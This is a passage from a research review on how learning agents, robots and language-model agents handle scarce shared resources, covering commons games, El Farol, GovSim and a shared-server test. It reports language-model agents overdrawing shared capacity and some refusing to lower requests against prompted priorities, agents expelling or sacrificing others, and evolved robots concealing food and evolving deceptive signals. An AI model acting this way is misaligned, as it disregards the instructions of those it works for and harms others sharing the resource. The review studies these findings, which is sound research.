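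Fighting produced one form of coordination. When two aggressive agents met, they typically took turns removing each other, so each had some time alone with the apples. This pattern depended on both continuing to fire, and each would have collected more apples if it had them to itself all the time. Someone who looked only at the harvest might conclude that the agents had agreed to alternate.

The two experiments do not show whether agents would stop fighting if a shortage ended. In the commons game, the agents kept firing as the stock recovered, but the recovery depended on the fighting, so scarcity remained a threat. Researchers could test whether agents keep fighting out of habit or because of scarcity by training them in a scarce environment and then permanently increasing the regrowth rate.

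### Spreading out and crowding together

Agents can also avoid competition by going elsewhere. In *Neural MMO*, Suarez, Du and colleagues (2019) built a larger world modelled on online role-playing games, where agents have to find food and water to survive and can attack each other. Agents get a reward of 1 for each step they survive. Food on a used-up square has a 2.5% chance of returning at each step, so it takes 40 steps on average to return.

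Agents explored more of a fixed map when more of them lived there at once. Suarez and colleagues also divided agents into as many as eight "species", each with its own neural network that its members shared and that learned separately from the others. A single species tended to follow one long path into the map, while eight species settled in different regions, even though nobody had rewarded the agents for keeping apart. This fits the definition of territoriality by mutual avoidance.

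Crowding seems to have driven the species apart, but they separated only if the environment was "sufficiently large and resource-rich". Staying in one region makes sense for a species only if the region has enough food to support all its members. Suarez and colleagues varied the number of agents and species, not the food supply, so they did not establish how much food is enough. The effect of crowding on exploration was also less clear on maps that changed during training, since agents in small populations explored widely too.

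Scarcity can draw agents together when food is hard to find. In *Emergent aggregation from collective foraging* (Muñoz-Gil, Lopez-Incera and colleagues, 2026), each agent learns only from its own finds and can't see the food. It can see other agents ahead of it, and whether any of them has just found something. If agents can see only a short distance, they search much as they would alone. If they can see beyond a certain distance, they learn to wait for a successful neighbour to appear and then head straight for it, so they gather in clusters even though they get no reward for being close together.

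With fewer food sites, agents began clustering at a shorter range of sight because searching alone was less productive. Clustering began only at a longer range if agents competed for each site, so that a site emptied by one was temporarily empty for all. A nearby agent would usually arrive before the food returned, so a successful neighbour was a useful guide only if it was far enough away for the food to return before the agent got there. At intermediate ranges, the competing agents kept further apart.

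Scarcity can thus make a rival worth approaching, because it is a source of information when food is hard to find, or worth avoiding, if its success means that the food is gone. Predicting whether agents will divide up a space requires knowing which effect is stronger.

In *Emergence of Internal State-Modulated Swarming in Multi-Agent Patch Foraging System*, Chaturvedi, El-Gazzar and van Gerven (2025) found that foragers moved closer together when they had less food in reserve. When the researchers altered the part of the neural network that tracked these reserves to make them seem lower, two foragers came together sooner, so low reserves probably caused the crowding. But the foragers all used one policy, which the researchers had evolved for the group, so the result does not show that independent learners would behave the same way.

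### Does the recovery hold up in newer experiments?

Later experiments have reproduced the collapse more consistently than the recovery. Caftory, Zemach and colleagues trained five agents in the commons game in *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (2026). With DQN, they reproduced the 2017 pattern, in which overuse is followed by a gradual recovery. With proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which many researchers now prefer, the agents exhausted the apples and never recovered, even with much longer training and different settings.

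Caftory and colleagues suggest that DQN recovers because, unlike PPO, it keeps learning from a store of older experience. Once all the agents harvest greedily, PPO agents' new experience comes only from an empty map, which gives them little to learn from. This is plausible, but they did not test it by giving PPO a similar memory. Random exploration could also contribute. Throughout training, the DQN agents in the 2017 experiment chose each action at random with a probability of at least 10%, so they kept firing the beam occasionally and could discover what it was useful for.

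In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran a version of the game with seven PPO agents on three maps. One map was open, and the others had rooms that agents could defend, with either one entrance or two. The selfish agents stripped all three maps almost equally, leaving fewer than two apples on average. If exclusion protected the resource, they should have done better on the maps with rooms.

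Guo and colleagues also varied how much weight each agent gave to a rival's apple relative to its own. The table gives the average return at each weight.

| Weight of a rival's apple | Open map | Rooms with one entrance | Rooms with two entrances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (selfish) | 67 | 71 | 69 |
| ¼ | 70 | 191 | 136 |
| ½ | 283 | 311 | 292 |
| ¾ | 393 | 323 | 328 |
| 1 (fully shared reward) | 420 | 338 | 342 |

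Walls made almost no difference to selfish agents, but agents that cared a little about each other, with a weight of ¼, had nearly three times the return in rooms with one entrance as on the open map. The walls limit how much damage an agent can do. On the open map, a single greedy agent among restrained ones was enough to ruin the harvest, because it took the last apple in patch after patch. In the rooms with one entrance, an agent that had emptied one room had to find its way into the other before it could take more apples.

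In these tests, an agent did better by showing restraint when the other agents were restrained. It did better by being greedy only when some of the others were greedy too. This is more hopeful than the situation in Perolat and colleagues' diagram, where firing was always better, but the selfish agents in these tests still ended up in the bad outcome. Independent learners may therefore never find a good equilibrium even when one exists, because they all start in a population where nobody has learned restraint.

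The results leave open whether exclusion can save a resource for PPO agents. In *SocialJax*, a spot with one apple nearby has a 0.001 chance of regrowth per step, compared with 0.01 in the original game, so the average wait is 1,000 steps instead of 100. This makes the resource easier to destroy and gives agents less time to learn what preserves it. Researchers would have to vary the learning method and the regrowth rate separately to find out which one prevents a recovery.

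In their main experiments, Guo and colleagues had all the agents share a single neural network, but the training curves were essentially the same when each agent had its own. The collapse therefore does not depend on the agents being copies of each other.

A larger total harvest may mostly benefit one agent. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) report in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* that independent learners again failed to preserve the apples. The total harvest was highest when agents could observe and consider each other's rewards, but almost all the additional apples went to a single agent. Harvests were also unequal on the walled maps of 2017, so in both experiments the total is a poor guide to how most agents fare.

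### When scarcity leads to farming

Scarcity made independent learners more cooperative in an experiment reported in *Emergence of agriculture in an artificial society of reinforcement learning agents* (Hamon, Sánchez-Fibla and colleagues, 2026). The agents chose between two foods. A wild plant appears at random and requires no work, but has little value. A crop is worth much more, but a weed crowds it out unless the agents intervene. They can remove weeds, carry water and spread seeds. Any agent can eat the crop, so one that tends it also feeds its rivals.

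Hamon and colleagues varied how fast the wild plant grew and how much the agents valued future rewards. Small groups took up farming only when wild food was scarce and the agents were far-sighted. The successful agents valued a reward 100 steps away at 90% of an immediate one, compared with 37% at the usual setting of the commons game. They learned to clear weeds in summer and to spread water and seeds in winter, and moved less as their crops grew.

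When wild food was plentiful, agents with the same foresight kept foraging, even though farming could have earned them more. Foraging already worked well enough that they had little reason to explore a more demanding alternative. In this comparison, which is another abundance control, the shortage caused cooperation. It made producing more food worthwhile, whereas a shortage in the Gathering game made it worthwhile to remove a rival. The effect of scarcity depends on what agents can do about it, and agents in the commons game cannot plant apples.

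Hamon and colleagues also tested what happens when the shortage ends. They gradually reduced the supply of wild food during training until the agents began to farm, then increased it again. The agents kept farming even when wild food returned to levels at which they had previously gathered. Scarcity was needed to start the cooperation but not to maintain it. Someone who looked only at the final stage would see agents cooperating when food was plentiful and might wrongly conclude that scarcity had played no part.

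These agents learned with PPO, so PPO learners can sometimes maintain a shared resource, despite the failures in the commons game. But farming emerged only in groups of up to about five. In larger groups, too many agents ate the crop without helping to grow it. The limit rose to about ten when agents stayed where they were between games instead of restarting at random positions, possibly because an agent that stays near its own plants gets more of the benefit from tending them.

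Larger groups succeeded when agents that did well could multiply. In this version, an agent that gathered enough reward produced a copy with the same policy, and one that did badly died. Agents that ate without farming could multiply in the same way, yet farming spread, and the population grew towards the maximum of 32. However, each newcomer started with a policy that already worked in that population, so the experiment shows that farming can spread through a large group by copying. This is easier than having many independent learners discover farming at the same time.

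Evolution also produced restraint in *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* (2023). Its world never resets, so agents and their descendants live with any damage they do. In the commons game, by contrast, the apples return at the start of every game, so an agent that strips the map goes without them for 1,000 steps at most. The evolved agents foraged sustainably and adjusted their behaviour to the amount of food and the presence of others. But the evolutionary set-up also allowed some kin selection, in which restraint spreads because it benefits an agent's relatives. This would not happen between rival companies' agents, because they would not be related.

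## Do robots divide up scarce space, or exclude one another from it?

Robots that work in the same area compete for floor space as well as for whatever they are collecting. Engineers often settle these conflicts in advance by giving each robot its own area or setting a rule for which robot goes first. Orderly behavior is therefore weak evidence that the robots learned to coordinate on their own.

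### How crowding slows a group down

When two robots come close, they usually stop, turn and drive around each other. Roboticists call this loss of time "interference". *Mathematical Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems* (Lerman, Galstyan and Hogg) models it for robots that search an arena for small pucks and carry them to a home area at its edge. At any moment, each robot is searching, carrying a puck home or avoiding another robot. The model tracks how many robots are in each state, but not where each one is.

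A trip home takes 16 seconds if nothing gets in the way. With N robots in the arena, it takes about

16 × (1 + 0.08 × τ × N) seconds

where τ is the time one avoidance takes. The 0.08 is the rate per second at which a robot on its way home meets each of the others. The rate is only half as high during the search, because robots crowd together near home. If each avoidance takes 3 seconds, the trip home takes 35 seconds with five robots and 54 with ten. If it takes 1.5 seconds, the trip takes 26 and 35 seconds.

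These figures understate the delay in large groups. Lerman and colleagues simulated one to ten robots with 20 pucks and found that a robot often needed several moves to get clear, so each avoidance took longer as the group grew. Once the model included this effect, it agreed well with the simulations. Each additional robot reduced the output of every other robot. As the group grew, the time to collect all the pucks fell at first, then rose once the group passed a certain size. *Characterizing The Limits of Linear Modeling of Non-Linear Swarm Behaviors* (2021) found strong agreement between a later model of this kind and experiments with large swarms, though the predictions were less accurate when objects were spread unevenly and did not form convenient clusters.

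The robots were mainly short of space near home. Lerman and Galstyan (2002), in *Mathematical model of foraging in a group of robots*, also examined robots that only pick objects up and don't deliver them. The total output of these groups kept rising with group size, though less than proportionally. Lerman and colleagues also discuss experiments by Sugawara and coworkers in which home was at the centre of the arena and less crowded. In those experiments, doubling the number of robots roughly halved the time needed to finish the task. This serves as a rough control with more abundant space, although the two set-ups also differed in other ways.

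Interference by itself is a form of overload, in which the robots react to one another but don't divide anything up. A company that owns all the robots in a warehouse can find the best number by trial. Two companies that share a warehouse have less reason to stop adding robots, because part of the slowdown from each new robot falls on the other company, just as the damage from each extra animal was shared among Hardin's herders.

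### Territories that designers assign

Schneider-Fontan and Mataric (1998), in *Territorial multi-robot task division*, gave each of four real robots its own territory in an area they had to clean up. If one robot broke down, the territories could change size so that the others could finish the job. The strategy worked less well as the group grew. This may be partly because adding robots makes the territories smaller and creates more borders between them.

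Robots can also work as a relay, or "bucket brigade", in which each carries an object part of the way and leaves it for the next. Shell and Mataric (2006), in *On foraging strategies for large-scale multi-robot systems*, ran thousands of simulations with hundreds of simple robots. They designed a controller that could be set anywhere between a full relay and ordinary foraging, where every robot follows the same routine. Settings surprisingly close to ordinary foraging, with a limited rule for settling conflicts over space, improved performance and reliability.

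A strict division of space is therefore not always the best solution, even for a designer who can impose one. Robots that learned to maximise their output would not necessarily end up with territories.

### Who goes first in a narrow corridor?

Dividing space into territories doesn't help when every robot has to use the same corridor. In *Rage Amongst the Machines*, Zuluaga (2005) gives the example of two robots, each 50 centimetres wide, that meet at a doorway 80 centimetres wide. One has to back off before either can get through.

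In 2000 Richard Vaughan and colleagues gave simulated robots a version of animal threat displays. Each robot displays a level of aggression through its movements, and the less aggressive one retreats. According to Zuluaga, teams with this mechanism completed more trips than otherwise identical teams without it. Vaughan and colleagues tried setting aggression at random, by a fixed ranking, and by how much free space a robot could see, and all three methods worked about equally well. An arbitrary label was enough, as in the Hawk–Dove game, because the main benefit came from having one robot give way.

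Zuluaga looked for a rule that would also pick the right winner. A robot that has almost reached the end of a corridor wastes more by backing out than one that has just entered. Zuluaga therefore made aggression proportional to the time a robot had already spent, either on the whole trip or only in the narrow section. In simulations with six robots, the whole-trip version beat random aggression only in special circumstances. The narrow-section version did better and also worked on real robots. But both versions compare only the two robots that meet, so a single robot facing a queue can win and force the whole queue to back up.

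Displays also take time. In *Cost, Precision, and Task Structure in Aggression-based Arbitration for Minimalist Robot Cooperation*, Mitra and Shell tested two real robots, each 33 centimetres wide, in a passage about 53 centimetres wide. The robots showed aggression by backing up and bumping into each other again, and the one that had come further through the passage backed up less. When they met near the middle of a long passage, they had come almost equally far and the contest took a long time. A fixed ranking worked better there. Mitra and Shell also considered letting a robot give up once it started losing ground. The first exchange alone would have correctly predicted the outcome of the full contest in about 90% of cases.

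A fixed ranking can shut out the lower-ranked robot. In one of Mitra and Shell's simulations, two robots crossed a 30-metre passage from opposite ends, and each then drove a circuit outside it before crossing again. When the higher-ranked robot's circuit was 15 or 20 metres long, it finished more than 15 laps in 20,000 seconds while the other made no progress. When both circuits were 145 metres long, the two robots finished almost the same number of laps.

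The distances suggest that the lower-ranked robot is excluded because its rival returns too soon. If both drive at the same speed, the lower-ranked robot needs the passage to itself for 30 metres of driving, but its rival returns after 15 or 20. They meet inside, and the lower-ranked robot has to back out. In the 20-metre case, the excluded robot had a 145-metre circuit outside the passage. Driving alone, the dominant robot would occupy the passage 60% of the time (30 of every 50 metres), and the other robot 17%. There was enough total time for both, but the gaps between the dominant robot's crossings were too short for the other to cross.

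This exclusion is a side effect of the design. The ranking only determines which robot backs off when two meet, and the same ranking was harmless on longer circuits.

Zuluaga mentions that robots may also compete for charging stations. Suppose a dominant robot leaves the only charger free for 40 minutes at a time, and another robot needs an hour for a full charge. The second robot gets two thirds of a charge and can work for a while, but it would gain nothing from getting two thirds of the way through the corridor. A fixed ranking is therefore riskier for resources that a robot has to use in one unbroken block. A single-lane bridge shared by driverless cars would be more like the corridor.

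### Robots that evolved to conceal food

In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) simulated groups of ten robots whose behaviour evolved in an arena three metres square. A food source and a poison source both gave off red light, and robots could tell them apart only at very close range. A robot gained a point for each unit of time near the food and lost one for each unit near the poison. Only eight robots could fit around the food at once, and they sometimes pushed each other away from it.

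Each robot could also emit blue light, which the others could see. Emitting it carried no direct penalty, and the researchers assigned it no meaning. A robot's "genome" of 33 numbers determined how its neural network turned what it sensed into movement and light. In each generation, the researchers tested 1,000 robots and bred the next generation from the 200 with the highest individual scores. They assigned the offspring to groups at random, so robots in a group were no more closely related to each other than to the rest of the population. They ran the experiment for 500 generations and repeated it 20 times.

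In a comparison experiment, the robots emitted blue light at random half the time, and evolution could not change this. As they became better at finding the food and staying there, more of the light came from around it. The light therefore indicated where the food was, and the robots evolved to approach it.

When light emission could evolve, the same thing happened at first. Mitri and colleagues measured how well the light indicated the direction of the food, from 0 for no information to 1 for a perfect guide. It peaked at 0.12 in generation 16. But a robot that lit up near the food attracted competitors, which tended to lower its score and leave it with fewer offspring. Over the following generations, robots emitted less light, especially near the food, without having to understand that they were hiding something. The information fell sharply until about generation 46.

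The concealment remained incomplete. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never emitted light near the food, but 11.2% emitted it there more than half the time. Mitri and colleagues explain that as the light becomes less informative, fewer robots follow it, so a robot loses less by emitting it and the pressure to conceal weakens. The supporting evidence is modest. Selection against light near the food was stronger when robots were more attracted to light, but the correlation averaged 0.13 and was statistically significant in 11 of the 20 repetitions.

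Frequent mutations could also have kept some robots emitting light. When Mitri and colleagues cut the mutation rate to a hundredth of its original value halfway through the experiment, robots emitted a third less light near the food. The light remained just as informative about the food's location, though, because more robots had gathered there.

Concealment excluded rivals only in a weak sense. It delayed robots that might otherwise have reached the food while there was still room, and a robot that got there early could stay until the end of the trial. But concealment did not target particular robots, and any robot could still find the food on its own. It was closer to withholding help than to defending a territory. Evolved signals can also mislead. *After 150 years of watching* describes an earlier experiment by Floreano and colleagues in which deceptive strategies emerged.

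The role of scarcity is plausible but untested. Both experiments had room for only eight robots at the food, so comparing them shows the effect of letting light emission evolve, but not the effect of crowding. Testing for that would require a control with room for all ten robots in a group. Even then, there might be some pressure to conceal the food, because only the top fifth of robots reproduced and a robot that helped a rival could lose its place in that fifth to the rival. That pressure should be small, since a robot's nine groupmates made up less than 1% of the population.

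### Giving way without a programmed rule

None of the robots in these experiments developed territories on their own. Schneider-Fontan and Mataric assigned territories to their robots, and Mitri and colleagues' robots all used the same food source. The simulated agents in the previous section provide clearer cases of unprogrammed territories.

Some evidence suggests that robots can evolve a right-of-way rule. *Regulatory mechanism predates the evolution of self-organizing capacity in simulated ant-like robots* describes robots that could lead each other to food along chemical trails, as ants do. The robots also needed a rule for giving way, because too many of them crowded onto the trails and got stuck.

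When both behaviours could evolve, giving way usually appeared before trail-following. At that stage it neither helped nor harmed the robots, but it later prevented jams, which allowed trail-following to spread. Crowding explains why giving way became useful, but not why it first appeared. By contrast, the farming agents in the previous section needed scarcity to start cooperating but not to continue.

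Robots that adapt individually can also make crowding worse. A robot can easily measure the time between its own collisions and use this to choose how to avoid other robots. But *Heterogeneous foraging swarms can be better* shows that robots which selfishly minimise the time they lose to collisions can reduce the whole swarm's output. A manoeuvre that frees one robot quickly may hold up several others. The paper proposes rewarding each robot for its marginal contribution, the difference it makes to the swarm's total output.

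*Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* argues more generally that a swarm achieves its designer's objective better when each robot's interests match the group's. A single owner can choose rewards that align these interests. Competing delivery companies whose robots share a pavement would have to agree on such rewards, but each would have an incentive to favour its own robots.

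## Do language-model agents keep their demand within a shared limit?

One owner can choose rewards that keep its robots out of each other's way, but no one sets the rewards for every program that calls a shared server. Each program decides when to request capacity, usually without information about what the others are about to do. In 1994, the economist W. Brian Arthur described this kind of decision using the example of a bar in Santa Fe, New Mexico.

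### The El Farol problem

In Arthur's version, 100 people decide each week whether to go to the bar, El Farol, which is pleasant only if no more than 60 turn up. They can't consult each other and know only how many people came in earlier weeks. A forecast that everyone shares proves wrong. *Statistical mechanics of socio-economic systems with heterogeneous agents* explains that the bar stays empty if everybody expects a crowd, and everybody may turn up if they all expect it to be empty.

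In Arthur's model, each person has several forecasting rules, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks", and follows whichever has worked best so far. *Shedding light on El Farol* (Challet, Marsili and Ottino, 2003) scores the rules by the quality of their advice, not their accuracy. If the bar's capacity is 60 and 59 people come, a person who forecast 5 goes and enjoys the evening, while a person who forecast 61 stays home and misses it. The paper also finds that average attendance tends towards capacity without the agents needing any intelligence. Coordination should therefore be judged by how far demand strays from the limit in each round, not by whether it averages out at the limit.

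Physicists often study a simpler version called the minority game. As *Competition, efficiency and collective behavior in the "El Farol" bar model* describes it, the capacity is half the group, and a choice succeeds if only a minority makes it.

A useful baseline is a group of N agents that share C units and each ask at random with probability p = C/N, so that average demand equals capacity. The chance that more than C of them ask is

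P(overload) = Σ (N choose a) pᵃ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵃ, summed from a = C + 1 to N

For three agents and one unit, the overload rate is the 25.9% given earlier. With four agents and two units, each agent asks with probability 1/2, so the 16 possible combinations of choices are equally likely. Exactly three agents ask in four of these combinations and all four ask in one, so the overload rate is 5/16, or 31.25%.

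Suppose that in some rounds all four agents rely on the same forecast and act alike, while in the others each flips its own coin. If ρ is the share of rounds in which they act alike, the overload rate is 31.25% + 18.75% × ρ, which reaches 50% when they always act alike. Programs that wait a random time before they retry avoid some of this overload.

Rewards can push overload much higher than similarity does. In a version of the game in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026), an agent scores 10 for going to the bar if there is room, −2 for going if there isn't, and 1 for staying home. If q is the chance of finding room, the average score for going is 10q − 2(1 − q), so a selfish agent should go whenever q is above a quarter. A large group of such agents would reach equilibrium only when the bar was overcrowded about three nights in four, so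 a badly chosen reward can cause frequent overload even when agents reason soundly.

Simple learners may eventually solve the problem by splitting into regulars and abstainers. Suppose two of four agents happen to go on several quiet nights. Their rewards make them more likely to go again, which leaves less room for the other two. Those two meet crowds more often and learn to stay away. Duffy and Hopkins (2004) show in *Learning, Information and Sorting in Market Entry Games* that learning theory predicts this sorting in a class of such games. Whitehead derives it for El Farol in *The El Farol Bar Problem Revisited*, with one group that always goes and another that almost never does.

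A perfectly sorted group neither overloads the resource nor wastes any of it. But the same agents go without every time, although nobody keeps them out by force. The prediction of sorting applies only to the long run. Duffy and Hopkins note that data from earlier experiments with people seemed to fit neither sorting nor independent random choice.

### Three or four agents, one or two units

Mori and Johnson ran this game 43 times with commercial language models, for 30 to 100 rounds each time. Each agent knew the number of players and the capacity, and saw how many agents had asked in the last five to ten rounds, but could not communicate. An agent scored +1 for asking when there was enough for everyone who asked, or for holding back when the others overloaded the system. Otherwise it scored −1.

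With four agents and two units, the larger models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds. The smaller ones (GPT-3.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku) did so in 53.8%. Agents deciding by coin flip would have overloaded it in 31.25%.

Similar reasoning, which Mori and Johnson blame for the overload, can't fully explain it for the larger models. An overload requires at least three requests, so an overload rate of 72.5% implies average demand of at least 0.725 × 3, or about 2.2 units. On average, the agents asked for more than the capacity, whether or not they asked at the same time.

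The scoring encouraged this. If all four agents asked 65% of the time, asking and holding back would win equally often, and 57% of rounds would overload. The smaller models came close to this equilibrium, and the larger ones overshot it. Overload can also persist without randomness. When exactly three agents ask, none gains by dropping out alone, because the other two would then fit within the limit and the one that held back would lose. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that the best strategy for earning points differs from the safest one. With three agents and one unit, asking half the time produces the most winners, but it overloads half of all rounds.

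The comparison between larger and smaller models is also not fully controlled. Mori and Johnson's prompts gave agents one of six personalities, including "neutral", and the runs varied the personalities and the source of randomness along with the models. Personality made a big difference when all three agents in a group had the same one:

| Personality of all three agents | Overload rate with one unit |
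|---|---|
| Risk-averse | 25% |
| Contrarian | 70% |
| Trend-follower | 81% |
| Optimist | 89% |

All these groups used larger models. The range of 64 percentage points is more than three times the gap between larger and smaller models, so a modest difference in the mix of personalities could account for much of that gap.

These groups also provide little evidence that agents acted in unison. Mori and Johnson calculate an index that is 3 when three agents' choices are uncorrelated and 1 when they are perfectly correlated. It was between 2.88 and 2.98 for the language models, compared with 2.80 for a control group of coin flippers. Three agents that each independently asked 80% of the time would overload the system in 90% of rounds, so a strong tendency to ask is enough to explain the optimists' overload rate.

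Letting agents communicate does not necessarily keep their demand within the limit. In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025), the agents could exchange messages. Mori and Johnson report that attendance fluctuated slightly above capacity in a 20-agent experiment of this kind.

### What the "tribes" were

The "tribalism" in the title of Mori and Johnson's paper refers to statistical clusters of behaviour. They pooled 154 agent instances from all the runs and used an algorithm to sort them into three clusters based on five measures, including how often each agent asked.

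| Cluster | Share of agents | Rounds in which the agent asked | Average longest wait for a unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Opportunistic" | 48.1% | 84.5% | 35.0 rounds |
| "Aggressive" | 27.3% | 58.6% | 10.6 rounds |
| "Conservative" | 24.7% | 20.0% | 73.5 rounds |

Each run had only three or four agents, so most members of a "tribe" never met. They did not recognise one another or act as a group. Researchers also choose how many clusters the algorithm returns, although a second method gave a similar division.

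The clusters partly reflect the personalities in the prompts. Most of the risk-averse agents (58%) ended up in the conservative cluster, while most of the optimists and trend-followers (73% to 74%) ended up in the opportunistic one.

Some conservative agents look like the abstainers that learning theory predicts, and three of them never obtained a unit in 100 rounds. But many were instructed to be cautious from the start, so their restraint may not have come from experience. The theory also predicts that demand from the agents who keep participating will fit within the capacity, but the opportunistic agents kept requesting units and succeeded only 13% of the time.

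The headline overload rate of 72.5% is hard to reconcile with a set of four-agent runs with larger models. In those runs, 19 of the 20 agents fell into the "aggressive" cluster, whose members took part in an overload in only 21% of rounds on average. If 72.5% of rounds were overloaded, the average agent would have to take part in an overload in at least 54% of rounds. Either these runs are not the source of the 72.5%, or one of the figures is wrong.

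### Seven small models

Johnson used much smaller models, with 124 to 410 million parameters, because phones, cars and medical devices may have to run their software without an internet connection. Two of the seven agents used GPT-2, and the other five each used a different model.

These agents did not reason about a shared resource. Each model received a list of recent attendance figures, such as "3,1,2,4,", and predicted the next number. Code outside the model then added up the probabilities of all numbers up to the capacity, which gave a forecast f of the chance that there would be room. Each agent also had a disposition d between 0 and 1, and it asked for a unit with probability

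d × f + (1 − d) × (1 − f)

If the forecast gives a 20% chance of room, an agent with d = 1 follows it and asks 20% of the time, while an agent with d = 0 does the opposite and asks 80% of the time.

Johnson compared five populations at every capacity from one unit to six. In the simplest, each agent asked at random with probability C/N. The others added learning, different models, or both, and the most elaborate also had the programmed grouping mechanism. The three populations with different models each played 20 runs of 500 rounds.

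At a capacity of one, the population with groups overloaded the system in 91.5% of rounds, while coin flippers would do so in 26%. With plenty of capacity, the two most elaborate populations had almost no overload. Coin flippers sharing six units would overload the system whenever all seven asked, which would happen in 34% of rounds. The ranking reversed at a capacity ratio (C/N) of about 0.5.

Johnson explains the result mostly by comparing the number of requests with capacity. In the population with groups, about three or four agents asked per round, and this number did not rise in step with capacity. That exceeds a capacity of one or two units but fits easily within five or six. Coin flippers ask more often as capacity grows, so they use more of it but also exceed it more often. At high capacity, the population with groups avoided overload partly by leaving units unused, which overload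 rates alone do not show.

Johnson also ran the experiment with 15 agents. Grouping reduced overload by 11.9 percentage points at a ratio of 0.40 and increased it by 8.9 points at 0.67. Opposing groups limit how many agents move together, which helps most when capacity is scarce. Because Johnson programmed the grouping, the result does not show that scarcity makes agents form groups.

Johnson reports that some individuals "profit handsomely" when the resource is scarcest. With one unit available, agents that followed their forecasts won 84.2% of the time in the population with groups. But holding back during an overload also counts as a win, and more than nine rounds in ten were overloaded, so most of these wins must have come from holding back.

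### When overuse destroys the resource

In the bar game, an overload spoils only one round. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced a simulation called GovSim in which overuse has lasting effects. Five copies of the same model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately decide how much to catch, and afterwards they see one another's catches and can talk. The remaining fish then double, up to that limit, but the stock collapses if it falls below five tons.

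Each agent can catch 10 tons a month forever if the lake starts full. If each catches 11, the stock falls to 90, 70 and then 30 tons at the start of the next three months, and in the fourth month the agents take everything. A small excess ruins the fishery, but the agents have time to notice the decline and correct it.

Most of the models that Piatti and colleagues tested in 2024 did not keep their demand within the shared limit. Each model was run 15 times, five times in each of three scenarios: fishing, shared pasture and river pollution. GPT-4o did best, sustaining the resource for all 12 months in eight runs. Many smaller models exhausted it in the first month. Communication reduced overuse by 21%, which fits the evidence from experiments with people. Agents also did better when the prompt pointed out what would happen if everyone took more than the sustainable amount, so part of the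 problem was that they didn't think through the consequences.

In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the fishing version and confirmed that large models could sustain the fish with or without the hint, while smaller ones failed without it. They also mixed models and found that strong performers could influence weaker ones to behave similarly. GovSim's early failures therefore don't reliably predict how newer models will behave, especially when the agents can talk.

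*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), a more recent version, tests whether agents can govern themselves when there isn't enough for everyone. The agents write their own rules and can fine one another, transfer resources or expel a member. When fish were abundant, self-government raised the survival rate of the whole group by 22.5 percentage points. This advantage disappeared when harvests could not support all five agents. Agents sacrificed others and sometimes themselves, and how readily they did so depended on a single sentence in the prompt as well as on scarcity.

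### An energy reserve with an abundance control

GovSim's standard version doesn't vary the degree of scarcity, but *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) does, while holding demand and instructions constant. Four copies of one model act as households that generate electricity by day and need more at night. After using its own supply, each household is short by 2.75 kilowatt-hours (kWh) per round, so together they need 11 kWh. They can draw on a shared reserve, contribute to it, or cut some of their consumption, and the power grid covers any remaining shortfall. They can't communicate or see what the others have withdrawn.

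The reserve starts with 30 kWh and can hold up to 60. In each round it gains

r × S × (1 − S/60)

where S is the amount it holds and r is the rate of renewal. It refills fastest when half full and not at all when empty. With r = 0.611, it gains 9.2 kWh at a level of 30 but only 6.9 at a level of 15. Heavy use can also reduce the amount it can hold.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues varied r so that demand was 80%, 100%, 110% or 120% of the fastest possible renewal. They ran each of three models ten times per condition, with 24 rounds per run. Their main measure is how far below half its capacity the reserve was at the end of each round, averaged over the run. A value of 0.4 means it was 40% below that level on average.

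| Model | 80% | 100% | 110% | 120% | 120%, more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 0 | 0.132 | 0.394 | 0.463 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0 | 0.005 | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.102 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.355 | 0.576 | 0.581 |

The agents preserved the reserve when it could meet their demand and depleted it when it couldn't. At the highest level of scarcity, they nearly emptied it in 29 of 30 runs. The same happened when the researchers restored fast renewal and raised demand instead, so slow renewal was not the cause. Of the language-model experiments described here, this one provides the clearest evidence that scarcity itself caused the overuse.

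The agents could have avoided running the reserve dry. At 120% of the fastest renewal rate, demand exceeds renewal by about 1.8 kWh per round, which is less than half a kWh per household out of a nightly need of 10 kWh. The reserve lasted 14 to 20 rounds on average, depending on the model, compared with about ten if the agents had drawn the full 11 kWh every round. They may have delayed depletion by cutting consumption, contributing energy or using their own batteries.

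Selfishness alone doesn't explain the result either. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that purely self-interested households would preserve the reserve at every level of scarcity if they valued service in the next round at 95% of service now, but at 90% would deplete it almost exactly as Grok did. The researchers conclude that the agents behaved like impatient optimisers, though poor planning, a partial understanding of renewal or a failure to coordinate could produce the same behaviour. More reasoning helped Gemini considerably and did not help the other two models, so poor planning may explain more of the failure in some models than in others.

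### Five services on one server

Huang and colleagues tested a setup closer to shared computing. Five agents provided image, text, video, code and voice services from one server with a capacity of 20 teraflops, a measure of computing speed. In each of five rounds, every agent requested between 2 and 8 teraflops. If the total request, X, exceeded 20, the server multiplied each request by (20/X)².

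Under this rule, asking for too much reduces the amount the group receives. If each agent requests 4, all five get 4. If each requests 8, the total is 40 and each gets 8 × (20/40)², or 2. But if four agents request 4 and the fifth requests 8, the fifth gets 5.6 and the others get 2.8 each. In any single round, an agent gets the most by requesting 8, whatever the others do. When all five do so, each gets half of what it could have had, as in Hardin's pasture.

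Overuse is therefore unsurprising when the prompt tells agents to put their own output first, but it continued when Huang and colleagues made staying within capacity the main goal and output the secondary one. That prompt and another that listed both goals without ranking them reduced the excess but didn't eliminate it. Some agents kept refusing to lower their requests, even though all of them received a report on the allocations and cuts after every round. With only five rounds, three repetitions and no comparison with a larger server, the test can't show whether the agents would eventually have learned restraint or how much the shortage mattered.

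### Half as many jobs

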